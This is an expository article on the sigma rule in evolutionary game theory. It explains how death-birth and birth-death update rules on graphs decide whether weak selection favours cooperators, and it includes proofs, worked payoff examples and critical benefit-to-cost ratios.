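# The sigma rule for cooperation on graphs and how sigma depends on the update rule

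## Games on graphs, update rules and weak selection

The sigma rule is a theorem in evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how strategies spread when the success of each depends on which others are present. It applies to two strategies, cooperation and defection, in a population where individuals meet only certain others. Under conditions set out below, a single number, sigma, is enough to describe how the pattern of meetings and the way strategies are copied affect the outcome. Each individual has a strategy, collects a payoff from those it meets and, without any reasoning, passes the strategy on more often if the payoff is high. Strategies can be passed on through biological inheritance or learning. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, interpret the same equations both ways, with a "parent" in the inheritance reading corresponding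 to a "teacher" in the learning one.

### The payoff matrix

Four numbers describe a game between two strategies.

| | against a cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| a cooperator earns | R | S |
| a defector earns | T | P |

The order of the four payoffs determines the type of game. In the prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S, so a defector earns more than a cooperator whether the opponent cooperates or defects. But two cooperators earn more than two defectors.

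The donation game is the simplest prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator gives the other player a benefit b at a cost c to itself, with b larger than c, and a defector gives nothing. This makes R = b - c, S = -c, T = b and P = 0. Switching from cooperation to defection raises a player's payoff by c whatever the opponent does, so R + P = S + T. This property, which most prisoner's dilemmas lack, makes the donation game much easier to analyse.

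In the stag hunt, R > T and P > S, so the best reply is to match the opponent. Suppose two hunters can bring down a stag together, worth 5 to each, while a hare is worth 3 and needs no partner. Then R = 5, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 3. Cooperation means hunting stag, which earns the most when both hunters do it but is risky. Against a partner equally likely to hunt either, a stag hunter expects 2.5 and a hare hunter 3, so hunting hare is risk-dominant. In general, cooperation is risk-dominant when R + S > T + P.

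If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, defectors take over in the donation game because they receive about as many benefits as cooperators but incur no costs. Restricting who meets whom can change this outcome.

### Players on a graph

A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Each point holds one individual, and two individuals joined by a line are neighbours. An individual's degree is its number of neighbours, and on a regular graph every individual has the same degree, k. A ring is regular with k = 2, a square grid that wraps around at the edges has k = 4, and the complete graph, in which all individuals are neighbours, represents the well-mixed population. The graph stays fixed while strategies spread, and the same lines determine who plays whom and who can replace whom.

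Each individual plays the game with all its neighbours and takes the average payoff. Its fitness is

fitness = 1 + w × payoff.

The 1 stands for everything else that affects reproduction, and the selection strength w sets how much the game counts. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) uses 1 - w + w × payoff instead. Dividing by 1 - w gives the form above with a slightly different w, so the two forms are equivalent when w is small.

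Some models add up payoffs instead of averaging them. On a regular graph, the total is k times the average, so this only multiplies w by k. On irregular graphs, the choice matters a good deal. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures*, studied a star, one hub joined to many leaves, with an imitation update rule. A large star supported cooperation in the donation game when b exceeded 3c if payoffs were totaled, but no benefit was large enough if they were averaged.

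### One death-birth step and one birth-death step

An update rule states how one individual comes to replace another. Two rules matter most here.

- Death-birth updating (DB): a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness.
- Birth-death updating (BD): the whole population competes to reproduce, in proportion to fitness, and the winner's offspring replaces a random neighbour of its parent.

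The two update rules behave differently on a graph, although they sound like the same process with the two halves swapped and are nearly equivalent in a well-mixed population. A ring of six players is enough to show the difference. The players are numbered 1 to 6, with player 6 next to player 1. Players 1, 2 and 3 cooperate and the others defect. They play the donation game with b = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.1.

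| Player | Strategy | Neighbours' strategies | Average payoff | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperate | one of each | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| 2 | cooperate | two cooperators | 4 | 1.40 |
| 3 | cooperate | one of each | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| 4 | defect | one of each | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | defect | two defectors | 0 | 1.00 |
| 6 | defect | one of each | 2.5 | 1.25 |

We start with a DB step in which player 4 dies. Its neighbours, players 3 and 5, compete for the empty place. Player 3, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour, has fitness 1.15. Player 5, a defector with two defecting neighbours, has fitness 1.00. The cooperator wins with probability 1.15/2.15, or about 53 per cent. If player 3 had died instead, player 2 with fitness 1.40 would have competed against player 4 with 1.25, and the cooperator would again have been more likely to win. Over all six possible deaths, the number of cooperators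 goes up with probability 0.178 and down with probability 0.157.

In a BD step from the same starting point, all six players compete to reproduce, and their fitnesses sum to 7.2. Player 2 is the most likely to reproduce, but its offspring can only replace player 1 or player 3, who already cooperate, so the number of cooperators stays the same. That number can change only when a player at a border reproduces. At the border between players 3 and 4, the cooperator reproduces with probability 1.15/7.2 and the defector with probability 1.25/7.2, and each sends its offspring across the border half the time. The same probabilities apply at the border between players 6 and 1. Over both borders, the number of cooperators goes up with probability 0.160 and down with probability 0.174.

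The same arrangement of players therefore tends to gain cooperators under DB and lose them under BD. This is only one of 64 arrangements, and the long-run outcome depends on every arrangement the population passes through. But the difference in who competes with whom is general. Under DB, the neighbours of a vacancy compete to fill it, while under BD the competition that matters is between neighbouring cooperators and defectors.

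### Neutral drift and weak selection

Without mutation, a finite population always ends up with a single strategy, even if only by chance. The fixation probability of a mutant is the probability that its descendants take over the whole population.

When w = 0, payoffs have no effect, and evolution is neutral drift. Exactly one of the N individuals alive today will be the ancestor of the entire later population, so their fixation probabilities sum to 1, and a mutant in a randomly chosen place fixes with probability 1/N on average. This holds on any connected graph, but on an irregular one the probability depends on where the mutant starts. For three players in a line under BD, Maciejewski and colleagues point out that two thirds of all replacements hit the middle player and only one sixth hit each end. A neutral mutant has a 1/5 chance of fixation in the middle and a 2/5 chance at either end.

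The average is 1/3, as expected, if the mutant's place is random. If mutants arise as faulty copies at birth, they appear most often in the middle, where births are most frequent, and the average drops to 4/15. This follows from a general formula for neutral mutants that Allen and McAvoy (2018) prove in *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure*. On regular graphs, both ways of placing the mutant give the same average under DB and BD, because individuals are replaced equally often at every place.

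Weak selection is a small push on this process. For a population of fixed size and w close to 0, a cooperator's fixation probability has the form

ρ_C = 1/N + w × (a weighted sum of R, S, T and P) + terms of order w².

The weights depend on the graph and the update rule. The terms of order w are linear in the payoffs because each payoff enters fitness multiplied by w. As w shrinks, the w² terms become negligible, and the sign of the weighted sum determines whether selection helps or hinders the mutant. The problem is tractable because the weights come from the neutral process, in which strategies don't affect who replaces whom. Allen and McAvoy formalize the method as a theorem that covers a broad class of models.

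Small w is biologically reasonable because any one game is only one of many influences on an individual's reproduction, but assuming weak selection also limits what the results cover. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, show this on a 100-by-100 grid under DB, with R = 1, T = 1.7 and the other payoffs zero. At a selection strength of 0.01, the pattern looked like neutral drift and soon settled on a single strategy. At 0.1, the two strategies continued to coexist in a fluctuating mixture. When selection is not weak, exact analysis is feasible only for special graphs such as stars.

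### What "favoured" means

Researchers use at least three tests of whether selection favours cooperation, and they do not always give the same answer.

Suppose that, with some probability u, a newborn mutates, ignoring its parent's strategy and adopting one of the two at random. The population then never settles permanently on one strategy, and the long-run average share of cooperators approaches a definite value, whatever the starting point. Selection favours cooperators if that value is above 1/2, the average under neutral drift, where the two strategies differ only in name. *Strategy selection in structured populations* (Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues, 2009) uses this definition for the sigma rule, and "favoured" has this meaning from here on.

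**A cooperator's fixation probability against a defector's.** Here the comparison is between ρ_C, the chance that one cooperator takes over a population of defectors, and ρ_D, the chance that one defector takes over a population of cooperators. When mutation is rare, this agrees with the frequency test. Each mutant then dies out or takes over before the next one appears, so the population is nearly always uniform and only occasionally flips. It leaves the all-defector state at a rate proportional to ρ_C and the all-cooperator state at a rate proportional to ρ_D. In the long run the flips in the two directions must balance, which puts the share of time spent in the all-cooperator state at

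ρ_C / (ρ_C + ρ_D).

This exceeds 1/2 exactly when ρ_C > ρ_D. Allen and McAvoy prove that the two tests agree for populations of fixed size with any spatial structure. The agreement also holds under biased mutation if the benchmark of 1/2 is adjusted for the bias. The simple version above assumes that the two kinds of mutant appear in the same way, and *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) also requires this for comparing ρ_C with ρ_D. The condition can fail on irregular graphs with total payoffs, where a uniform population of cooperators may produce mutants at a different rate, or in different places, than a uniform population of defectors. When mutation is common, fixation probabilities no longer determine which strategy is favored, and only the frequency test applies.

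A lone cooperator is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over a population of size N if its fixation probability, ρ_C, exceeds 1/N. Wang and colleagues count cooperation as successful when this condition holds. The condition doesn't consider how likely a lone defector is to take over a population of cooperators, which matters for games in general.

The stag hunt above is a case in point. For large regular graphs under DB and weak selection, Ohtsuki and colleagues derived approximate conditions for both fixation tests. With k = 4 they are:

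- ρ_C > ρ_D when 5R + 3S > 3T + 5P;
- ρ_C > 1/N when 25R + 23S > 13T + 35P.

With R = 5, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 3, the condition for ρ_C > ρ_D becomes 25 > 24, which holds, but the condition for ρ_C > 1/N becomes 125 > 144, which fails. Exchanging the roles of the strategies shows that ρ_D is also below 1/N. Each strategy therefore resists invasion by the other, and cooperation is favoured only because it resists slightly better. In games where the rarer strategy earns more, both ρ_C and ρ_D can exceed 1/N, and one of the two strategies is still more abundant in the long run. An example is the snowdrift game, in which the best reply is to do the opposite of one's opponent.

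In the donation game, R + P = S + T, so weak selection that raises ρ_C above 1/N also lowers ρ_D below 1/N, and the two fixation tests agree. This makes it easy to mistakenly apply a result about one test to another game where it no longer holds.

### From spatial games to a general theorem

Interest in the subject grew after 1992, when Martin Nowak and Robert May put the prisoner's dilemma on a grid and let players copy successful neighbours. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* describes their model, in which each player met only the four or eight players closest to it. Cooperators survived in computer simulations, although standard theory predicted their extinction. In 2006 Ohtsuki and colleagues found that on large regular graphs under weak selection, cooperation succeeds in the donation game under DB when b/c > k, but never under BD. That result covered particular graphs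 and update rules, and each new model seemed to need a separate calculation. In 2009 Tarnita and colleagues proved that the answers share one form: for any two-strategy game, and for almost any population structure and update rule, weak selection favours cooperators exactly when sigma R + S > T + sigma P.

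## The sigma rule, its proof and its meaning

### The theorem and its three assumptions

The theorem covers a population of fixed size N whose members collect payoffs from those they meet. A graph can specify who meets whom, but Tarnita and colleagues also allow populations divided among islands and populations in which individuals meet only those who share some trait with them. A state of the population is a full record of everyone's strategy and position, and the number of possible states must be finite.

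At each step, the update rule gives the probability of moving from the present state to any other. These probabilities depend on everyone's fitness, which is 1 + w × payoff as before. A payoff can be a total or an average, as long as it is built only from R, S, T and P. Each newborn mutates with probability u, which is above zero.

Tarnita and colleagues make three assumptions:

1. The transition probabilities are differentiable at w = 0, so a very small w changes them by an amount proportional to w.
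2. The update rule treats the two strategies alike. If cooperators and defectors exchange names, and the payoffs move with the names, the process stays the same.
3. In the game where S = 1 and R, T and P are all 0, selection does not disfavour cooperators.

Under these assumptions there is a number sigma such that, for weak selection, cooperators are more abundant than defectors in the long run exactly when

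sigma R + S > T + sigma P.

Sigma can depend on the population structure, the update rule, N and u, but not on the four payoffs. The rule is often more convenient in the form sigma × (R - P) > T - S.

### The proof

Let x_s be the share of cooperators in state s, and let p_s be the share of time that the population spends in that state in the long run. Because of mutation, the p_s do not depend on the starting point. The long-run average share of cooperators is

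average share = sum over all states of x_s × p_s.

A state with three cooperators among ten players has x_s = 0.3 in every game, so payoffs can change the average only by changing how much time the population spends in each state.

The next step is to expand p_s for small w. In the long run the flow into each state equals the flow out of it, which gives linear equations with the transition probabilities as coefficients. Solving them takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so if the transition probabilities vary smoothly with w near zero, the p_s do too. The only possible exception is a division by zero at w = 0, which can't happen because it would make a probability infinite.

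Payoffs enter fitness only in the products wR, wS, wT and wP. A term with one factor of w therefore contains exactly one payoff. The expansion can include wR or w²RS, but never w on its own and never wRS. To first order, then, the average must have the form

average share = 1/2 + w × (k1 R + k2 S - k3 T - k4 P) + terms of order w².

The numbers k1 to k4 depend on the structure, the update rule, N and u. The leading 1/2 is the average under neutral drift. For small enough w, selection favours cooperators when k1 R + k2 S > k3 T + k4 P.

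So far there are four unknown coefficients. Exchanging the names of the strategies cuts them to two. R and P change places, and so do S and T. Because the update rule treats the strategies alike, the individuals now called cooperators have the average share that defectors had before, so the first-order term must change sign:

k1 P + k2 T - k3 S - k4 R = -(k1 R + k2 S - k3 T - k4 P).

This is true for all values of the payoffs, which is possible only if the coefficients of each payoff agree on the two sides. Comparing those of R gives k1 = k4, and comparing those of S gives k2 = k3. (The published proof compares the two inequalities instead of the two first-order terms. It has to allow for an unknown positive factor between them, and then shows that the factor is 1 because exchanging the names twice restores the original game.)

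The condition has shrunk to

k1 (R - P) + k2 (S - T) > 0.

Dividing by k2 gives the sigma rule with sigma = k1/k2, but a negative k2 would reverse the inequality. In the game with S = 1 and zeros elsewhere, the first-order term is k2, so if selection does not disfavour cooperators in that game, k2 cannot be negative. If k2 is 0 and k1 is positive, sigma is infinite and the condition becomes R > P.

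A population of two players under BD is small enough to follow the whole argument with explicit numbers. There are three kinds of state: two cooperators, two defectors, or one of each. In the mixed state the cooperator earns S and the defector earns T, so the cooperator reproduces with probability

(1 + wS) / (2 + wS + wT), or about 1/2 + w(S - T)/4.

The offspring replaces the other player. Balancing the flows between the states, with mutation included, gives

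average share = 1/2 + w × (2 - u)(S - T)/8 + terms of order w².

Here k1 = k4 = 0 and k2 = k3 = (2 - u)/8, so sigma is 0 and cooperators do better when S > T. R and P do not affect this condition because a cooperator and a defector can compete only when they have just played each other.

### How much rests on each assumption

Differentiability gives the linear form and is a mild requirement. It holds for DB and BD, for rules that replace the whole population at once, and for pairwise comparison, in which an individual compares its payoff with that of one other and copies it with a probability that depends smoothly on the difference. In an earlier draft of the 2009 paper, Tarnita and colleagues used a stricter condition, that either birth or death be independent of payoff and equally likely for everybody. DB meets this condition, but BD does not, because an individual with successful neighbours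 is more likely to be replaced. The published proof needs only smoothness, so it covers both. It does not cover rules that always copy the best-scoring neighbour, because they are not smooth at w = 0.

Symmetry matters more, because without it the condition would still be linear in the payoffs but would need up to four separate weights, and the starting point might not be 1/2. The assumption rules out any advantage a strategy gets from something other than the payoff matrix, such as mutation that produces defectors more often than cooperators.

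The condition on the sign of k2 only sets the direction of the inequality. In the game used to test it, the cooperator gains whenever the two strategies meet and nobody else gains, so Allen and Nowak (2014), in *Games on graphs*, describe the game as trivially favouring cooperation. The condition could fail if higher payoffs made individuals less fit. *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics* (2018) replaces the usual link between payoff and fitness with a general function, and finds that a constant determined by that function sets the inequality's direction.

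### The complete graph

On the complete graph everybody plays everybody else, so the number of cooperators, i, is all that matters. Each cooperator has i - 1 cooperators and N - i defectors to play against. Each defector has i cooperators and N - i - 1 defectors. The average payoffs are

cooperator: [R(i - 1) + S(N - i)] / (N - 1)

defector: [T i + P(N - i - 1)] / (N - 1).

Suppose mutation is rare, so that we compare the fixation probabilities ρ_C and ρ_D. To go from one cooperator to N, or back, the population must pass through every number in between. The ratio ρ_D/ρ_C is therefore a product with one factor for each number of cooperators i from 1 to N - 1. Each factor is the chance of losing a cooperator divided by the chance of gaining one. Under BD this is the defectors' fitness divided by the cooperators' fitness, which for small w is 1 - w × (cooperator payoff - defector payoff). Multiplying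 factors close to 1 amounts to adding their deviations from 1, so ρ_C exceeds ρ_D when the sum of the payoff differences is positive.

In that sum, the weights i - 1 on R add up to (N - 1)(N - 2)/2, as do the weights N - i - 1 on P. The weights on S and T each add up to N(N - 1)/2. After division by N - 1, the total is

[(N - 2)R + N S - N T - (N - 2)P] / 2.

It is positive when R(N - 2)/N + S > T + P(N - 2)/N. This is the sigma rule with

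sigma = (N - 2)/N.

Under DB, the individual that dies cannot compete for its own place. To first order in w, this multiplies every payoff difference by (N - 2)/(N - 1). This common factor does not change the sign of the sum, so sigma is the same.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob derived the condition in economics in 1993, before the theorem, for a process in which only the appearance of mutants is random. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, showed that it does not require rare mutation or, for many update rules, weak selection. They pair each population containing i cooperators with the one containing N - i. The payoff differences between cooperators and defectors in the two populations add up to the same number for every i. When that number is zero, any advantage cooperators have at i equals the advantage defectors have at N - i,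 so the population spends equal time at both and the two strategies are equally abundant. Raising R or S, or lowering T or P, favours cooperators.

This argument holds at any selection strength if the update rule depends only on the difference between the two payoffs. Pairwise comparison has this property, and so does BD if fitness grows exponentially with payoff. If fitness equals 1 + w × payoff, the argument holds only when selection is weak.

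Sigma falls below 1 here because nobody plays against himself. In a population split evenly between the strategies, every player has N/2 - 1 opponents of his own strategy and N/2 of the other, a ratio of (N - 2)/N. In a population of ten, that is 4 to 5, or 0.8. When Antal and colleagues let individuals also collect a payoff from playing themselves, the two numbers were equal and the condition became R + S > T + P at every population size. Allen and Nowak treat self-play as a line joining a point to itself, and their formulas for DB and BD both give sigma = 1 on the complete graph when every point has such a line.

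The missing opponent hardly matters in a large population, but it can determine which strategy is more abundant when the payoffs are nearly balanced. Antal and colleagues give the example R = 10, S = 3, T = 11, P = 1. Here R - P = 9 and T - S = 8, so cooperators are more abundant than defectors only if sigma exceeds 8/9. They are less abundant in populations of up to 17, equally abundant at 18 and more abundant from 19 upwards.

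### What sigma measures

The sigma rule has the same form as a comparison between two average payoffs. Suppose a player meets an opponent with his own strategy with probability sigma/(1 + sigma), and an opponent with the other strategy otherwise. On average, he earns (sigma R + S)/(1 + sigma) if he cooperates and (T + sigma P)/(1 + sigma) if he defects. Cooperating has the higher average payoff exactly when the sigma rule holds.

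With sigma = 1, a player is equally likely to meet its own kind or the other, and the rule is risk dominance, R + S > T + P. With sigma = 3, it meets its own kind three times out of four. As sigma grows without limit, this share approaches one and the rule becomes R > P, which means that two cooperators earn more than two defectors. With sigma = 0, a player never meets its own kind and the rule is S > T, as it was in the population of two.

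Tarnita and colleagues describe sigma as the degree to which individuals with the same strategy are more likely (above 1) or less likely (below 1) to interact than individuals with different strategies, but only for the purpose of deciding which strategy is more abundant. Sigma can't be found by counting who is next to whom, because it also depends on who competes with whom, which a snapshot of the population doesn't show. As Allen and Nowak point out, DB and BD are the same process on a regular graph when there is no selection. They therefore produce the same clusters of cooperators and defectors, but sigma differs between them. The theorem also does not require sigma to be positive, though it was in all of the 2009 examples. A negative sigma could not be interpreted as the odds of meeting someone with the same strategy.

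In stag hunts, selection can favor the more rewarding outcome over the safer one when sigma is above 1. Cooperation is Pareto efficient in such a game when R > P, meaning that everybody is better off if all cooperate than if all defect, but defection can still be risk dominant. As sigma rises from 1, R and P carry more weight, and for very large sigma selection favors whichever strategy is Pareto efficient.

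Below 1, sigma can favour spite, which means paying a cost to harm someone else. Suppose a spiteful player pays c to take an amount h from the other player, and an ordinary player does nothing. With spite in the place of cooperation, R = -h - c, S = -c, T = -h and P = 0, and the sigma rule becomes

h × (1 - sigma) > c × (1 + sigma).

If sigma is 1 or more, no amount of harm is enough for spite to succeed. On the complete graph, where sigma = (N - 2)/N, the condition is h > (N - 1)c. This is because spite succeeds when it lowers the attacker's payoff by less than it lowers the average payoff of the others. The attacker loses c, and taking h from one of the N - 1 others lowers their average payoff by h/(N - 1). The harm must therefore be more than nine times the cost in a population of ten and more than 999 times the cost in a population of a thousand, which is why this kind of spite is limited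 to small groups.

### Converting between sigma and the critical ratio

Putting R = b - c, S = -c, T = b and P = 0 into the sigma rule gives the condition for the donation game:

b × (sigma - 1) > c × (sigma + 1).

When sigma is above 1, both sides can be divided by c × (sigma - 1), and selection favours cooperators if b/c exceeds the critical ratio

(b/c)* = (sigma + 1)/(sigma - 1).

When sigma equals 1, the condition is 0 > 2c, which fails for any positive cost, so there is no critical ratio. When sigma is below 1, sigma - 1 is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality and gives b/c < (sigma + 1)/(sigma - 1). For sigma between -1 and 1, the right-hand side is negative, so no positive benefit satisfies the condition. A sufficiently large negative benefit does satisfy it, which is the spite condition again with h = -b.

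A negative critical ratio therefore means that cooperation never succeeds and spite can, even though every positive b/c exceeds the ratio. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) follows the same convention, requiring b/c to exceed the critical ratio only if that ratio is positive and treating a negative ratio as a sign that selection favours spite.

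Solving for sigma gives the inverse:

sigma = ((b/c)* + 1)/((b/c)* - 1).

It is the same formula with the two quantities exchanged. A few values show the shape of the relationship.

| sigma | Matching odds of meeting one's own strategy | The sigma rule becomes | (b/c)* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete graph, N = 2, BD) | 0 | S > T | -1 |
| 0.8 (complete graph, N = 10) | 4/9 | 0.8R + S > T + 0.8P | -9 |
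| 1 | 1/2 | R + S > T + P | none |
| 1.1 | 11/21 | 1.1R + S > T + 1.1P | 21 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3R + S > T + 3P | 2 |
| infinite | 1 | R > P | 1 |

A sigma barely above 1 helps cooperators little. When sigma is 1.1, the benefit must be more than 21 times the cost, and when sigma is 1.01, more than 201 times. When sigma is infinite, selection favors cooperation whenever the benefit exceeds the cost.

No positive sigma corresponds to a critical ratio between -1 and 1, which gives a quick check on published values. For BD on regular graphs, Tarnita and colleagues print (b/c)* = -1/(N - 1) next to sigma = (N - 2)/N. But that sigma gives a ratio of -(N - 1), the value found above for the complete graph, so the printed ratio is a misprint.

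### Why the donation game is enough

Sigma is the same for all games on a given graph with a given update rule and mutation rate. Finding the tipping point in one suitable family of games, usually the donation game, therefore gives sigma and the condition for every other game. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) derives the critical ratio for the donation game on an arbitrary graph, then converts it into sigma to cover all two-strategy games.

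This special game can stand in for all the rest, even though in most of them two cooperators may produce more or less together than the sum of what each contributes. In 2007 Wild and Traulsen argued that studying such synergy under weak selection requires the general payoff matrix. Tarnita and colleagues replied that synergy makes no difference to which strategy is more abundant.

The reason can be read off the proof. Only the differences R - P and T - S appear in the final condition, and for any game there is a donation game in which these differences are the same. It has

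b = [(T - S) + (R - P)]/2 and c = [(T - S) - (R - P)]/2.

To first order in w, the two games give the same average share of cooperators. The algebra still holds if the matching b or c is negative, in which case "donating" means harming someone or benefiting oneself. The quantity R + P - S - T measures synergy, and adding the same amount to R and P can give it any value without changing R - P.

The donation game is easier to analyse than a general game because it requires less information about the neutral process. A player's payoff in the donation game is the sum of two parts, one set by his own strategy and the other by his partner's, so we can work out how payoffs vary around a cooperator from how often pairs of individuals share a strategy. In a general game, the payoff depends on both players' strategies jointly, so the calculation also involves the cooperator at the centre and needs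 the probability that three individuals all share a strategy.

With two strategies, though, how often pairs match determines how often all three individuals in a triple match. Among any three individuals, either all three pairs match or exactly one does. If all three individuals match with probability q, the expected number of matching pairs is 3q + (1 - q), or 1 + 2q, so q can be calculated from how often each pair matches. McAvoy and Wakeley (2020), in *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory*, use this fact to calculate the effect of an arbitrary two-strategy game from pairs alone. This method fails with three strategies, because three individuals may then all differ.

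Their paper fills a gap that the 2009 proof left open. The proof shows that sigma exists, but gives no general way to compute it. McAvoy and Wakeley write out both coefficients, k1 and k2, for any population of fixed size and structure. The formulas have three ingredients:

- how much each position in the population contributes to later generations, with mutation taken into account;
- how likely any two positions are to hold the same strategy when w = 0;
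- how much a change in one individual's fitness alters the chance that another is replaced.

Most of the calculation is finding the probability that each pair of individuals agrees. These N(N - 1)/2 probabilities must be solved for simultaneously, and a population of 100 has 4,950 of them.

Other one-parameter games can replace the donation game. If R = 1 and S = P = 0, the rule reduces to sigma > T, so sigma is the value of T at which the two strategies are equally abundant. Tarnita and colleagues checked the theorem by simulating a two-parameter version. They fixed R = 1 and P = 0, varied S and T, and averaged two million runs for each combination. If the sigma rule is right, the combinations that make the two strategies equally abundant lie on the straight line T = S + sigma. The simulations matched this prediction on a ring, a star, a regular graph and a random graph, each with between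 five and ten players. The line's position also depended on the mutation rate. For a five-player ring under DB, sigma was 1.271 at a mutation rate of 0.2, compared with a theoretical 1.4 when mutation is rare.

### Two games worked through

When R > P, the sigma rule can be rewritten as a threshold that depends only on the game:

sigma > (T - S)/(R - P).

*Relationships between dilemma strength and fixation properties in coevolutionary games* (2019) uses this form, and also splits the threshold into 1 plus two measures of how severe the dilemma is. The algebra is short. T - S is the sum of R - P, T - R and P - S, so

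(T - S)/(R - P) = 1 + (T - R)/(R - P) + (P - S)/(R - P).

A player gains T - R by defecting against a cooperator and P - S by defecting against a defector. Universal cooperation yields R - P more than universal defection. The larger the two gains from defecting are relative to R - P, the more help cooperators need from the population structure.

The game with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2 is a stag hunt, since 4 > 3 and 2 > 0. Mutual cooperation yields twice the payoff of mutual defection, but defection is risk-dominant because 3 + 2 > 4 + 0. Defecting instead of cooperating loses 1 against a cooperator and gains 2 against a defector. Dividing these by R - P = 2 gives the terms -1/2 and 1, so the threshold is 1 - 1/2 + 1 = 1.5.

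With R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, and R - P is again 2, so the threshold is 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.5.

The table compares the two sides of the rule for three values of sigma. A complete graph of ten players has sigma = 0.8. Large regular graphs with k = 4 under DB have sigma = 5/3, and multiplying their sigma rule by 3 gives the condition 5R + 3S > 3T + 5P from the previous section. Large rings under DB have sigma = 3.

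| sigma | Stag hunt: sigma R + S against T + sigma P | Prisoner's dilemma: sigma R + S against T + sigma P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.2 against 4.6, defectors favoured | 2.4 against 5.8, defectors favoured |
| 5/3 | 6.67 against 6.33, cooperators favoured | 5 against 6.67, defectors favoured |
| 3 | 12 against 9, cooperators favoured | 9 against 8, cooperators favoured |

The matching donation games lead to the same results. The stag hunt corresponds to b = 2.5 and c = 0.5, so b/c = 5, and the prisoner's dilemma to b = 3.5 and c = 1.5, so b/c = 7/3. Under DB on a large regular graph, cooperation requires b/c > k, where k is the number of neighbours each player has. Cooperators therefore win the stag hunt with up to four neighbours each, but win this prisoner's dilemma only with two.

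### What sigma leaves out

The rule depends only on R - P and T - S, so it gives the same result for games that share those differences, even when the games lead to quite different behavior. The stag hunt above, the snowdrift game with R = 3, S = 2, T = 5 and P = 1, and the donation game with b = 2.5 and c = 0.5 all have R - P = 2 and T - S = 3, so their threshold is 1.5. On a large regular graph with k = 4 under DB, sigma is 5/3, so cooperators are more abundant in all three games.

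Evolutionary stability separates them. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population in which everybody uses it can resist a small share of invaders. Allen and Nowak report a condition, which Ohtsuki and Nowak found with an approximate method, for cooperation to be stable under DB and weak selection:

(k² - 1)R + S > (k² - k - 1)T + (k + 1)P.

Exchanging R with P and S with T gives the corresponding condition for defection. For k = 4, the two conditions are 15R + S > 11T + 5P and 15P + T > 11S + 5R.

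| Game (R, S, T, P) | Is cooperation stable? | Is defection stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt (4, 0, 3, 2) | yes, 60 > 43 | yes, 33 > 20 |
| Snowdrift (3, 2, 5, 1) | no, 47 < 60 | no, 20 < 37 |
| Donation (2, -0.5, 2.5, 0) | yes, 29.5 > 27.5 | no, 2.5 < 4.5 |

Selection pushes the population towards whichever strategy is already common enough in the stag hunt, towards a mixture of both in the snowdrift game, and towards cooperation from any starting point in the donation game. Predicting whether cooperators and defectors will coexist requires the full payoff matrix, and Tarnita and colleagues caution that their theorem does not replace analysing it.

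The stag hunt in the previous section showed that the sigma rule also does not determine whether ρ_C exceeds 1/N. The exception is when R + P = S + T, a property known as equal gains from switching. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* (2026), which studies populations where the game varies from one encounter to the next, therefore proves a separate theorem for each comparison.

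Sigma also doesn't measure the size of the effect. It is the ratio k1/k2, so doubling both coefficients doubles the advantage of the favoured strategy and leaves sigma unchanged. For example, DB and BD both have sigma = (N - 2)/N on the complete graph, but the game has slightly less effect under DB. With ten players and rare mutation, the first-order effect under DB is 8/9 of that under BD. Under weak selection the advantage is small in any case, and a strategy with an average share of only 50.1 per cent still counts as favoured. McAvoy and Wakeley's formulas give the two coefficients separately, so they can be used to calculate how far the average share lies from 1/2 as well as on which side.

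Sigma also contains no information about time. "More abundant in the long run" means more abundant on average over a history that may be extremely long. Antal and colleagues note that in games like the stag hunt, under strong selection, a lone mutant of either strategy has very little chance of taking over. If mutations are also rare, a population that starts out defecting may keep defecting for a very long time, even when the long-run average favours cooperation.

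## Sigma on large regular graphs

### One border on a long ring

On a ring, offspring land next to their parent, so the descendants of a mutant form one unbroken block. Until another mutation occurs, the population can change only at the two ends of that block. We need to study only one of these borders, with cooperators on the left and defectors on the right. We assume that each block has at least three members.

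| Position | Neighbours | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| second cooperator from the border | two cooperators | R |
| cooperator at the border | one of each | (R + S)/2 |
| defector at the border | one of each | (T + P)/2 |
| second defector from the border | two defectors | P |

When two individuals with payoffs f and g compete for one place, the first wins with probability

(1 + wf) / (2 + wf + wg), or about 1/2 + w(f - g)/4.

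Under DB, the border moves right when the defector at the border dies and the border cooperator beats the second defector. Given that death, this happens with probability

1/2 + w × [(R + S)/2 - P]/4.

The border moves left when the cooperator at the border dies and the border defector beats the second cooperator, with probability

1/2 + w × [(T + P)/2 - R]/4.

Both deaths are equally likely, so the border tends to move right when the first probability is larger. The difference between them is w/4 times

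(R + S)/2 - P - (T + P)/2 + R = (3R + S - T - 3P)/2.

Cooperators gain ground when 3R + S > T + 3P, so sigma = 3. The border cooperator earns R/2 + S/2 and the second cooperator earns R, so their combined payoff is 3R/2 + S/2.

Under BD, only the fitness of the two players at the border matters, as on the ring of six players in the opening section. Cooperators spread when (R + S)/2 > (T + P)/2, so sigma = 1.

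That ring had R = 4, S = -1, T = 5 and P = 0, so 3R + S - T - 3P is 6 and R + S - T - P is -2. The signs agree with the earlier count for that ring. Over both borders, the formula for DB predicts that the chance of gaining a cooperator exceeds the chance of losing one by 0.025. The exact difference was 0.021. The prediction is slightly off because w = 0.1 is not very small.

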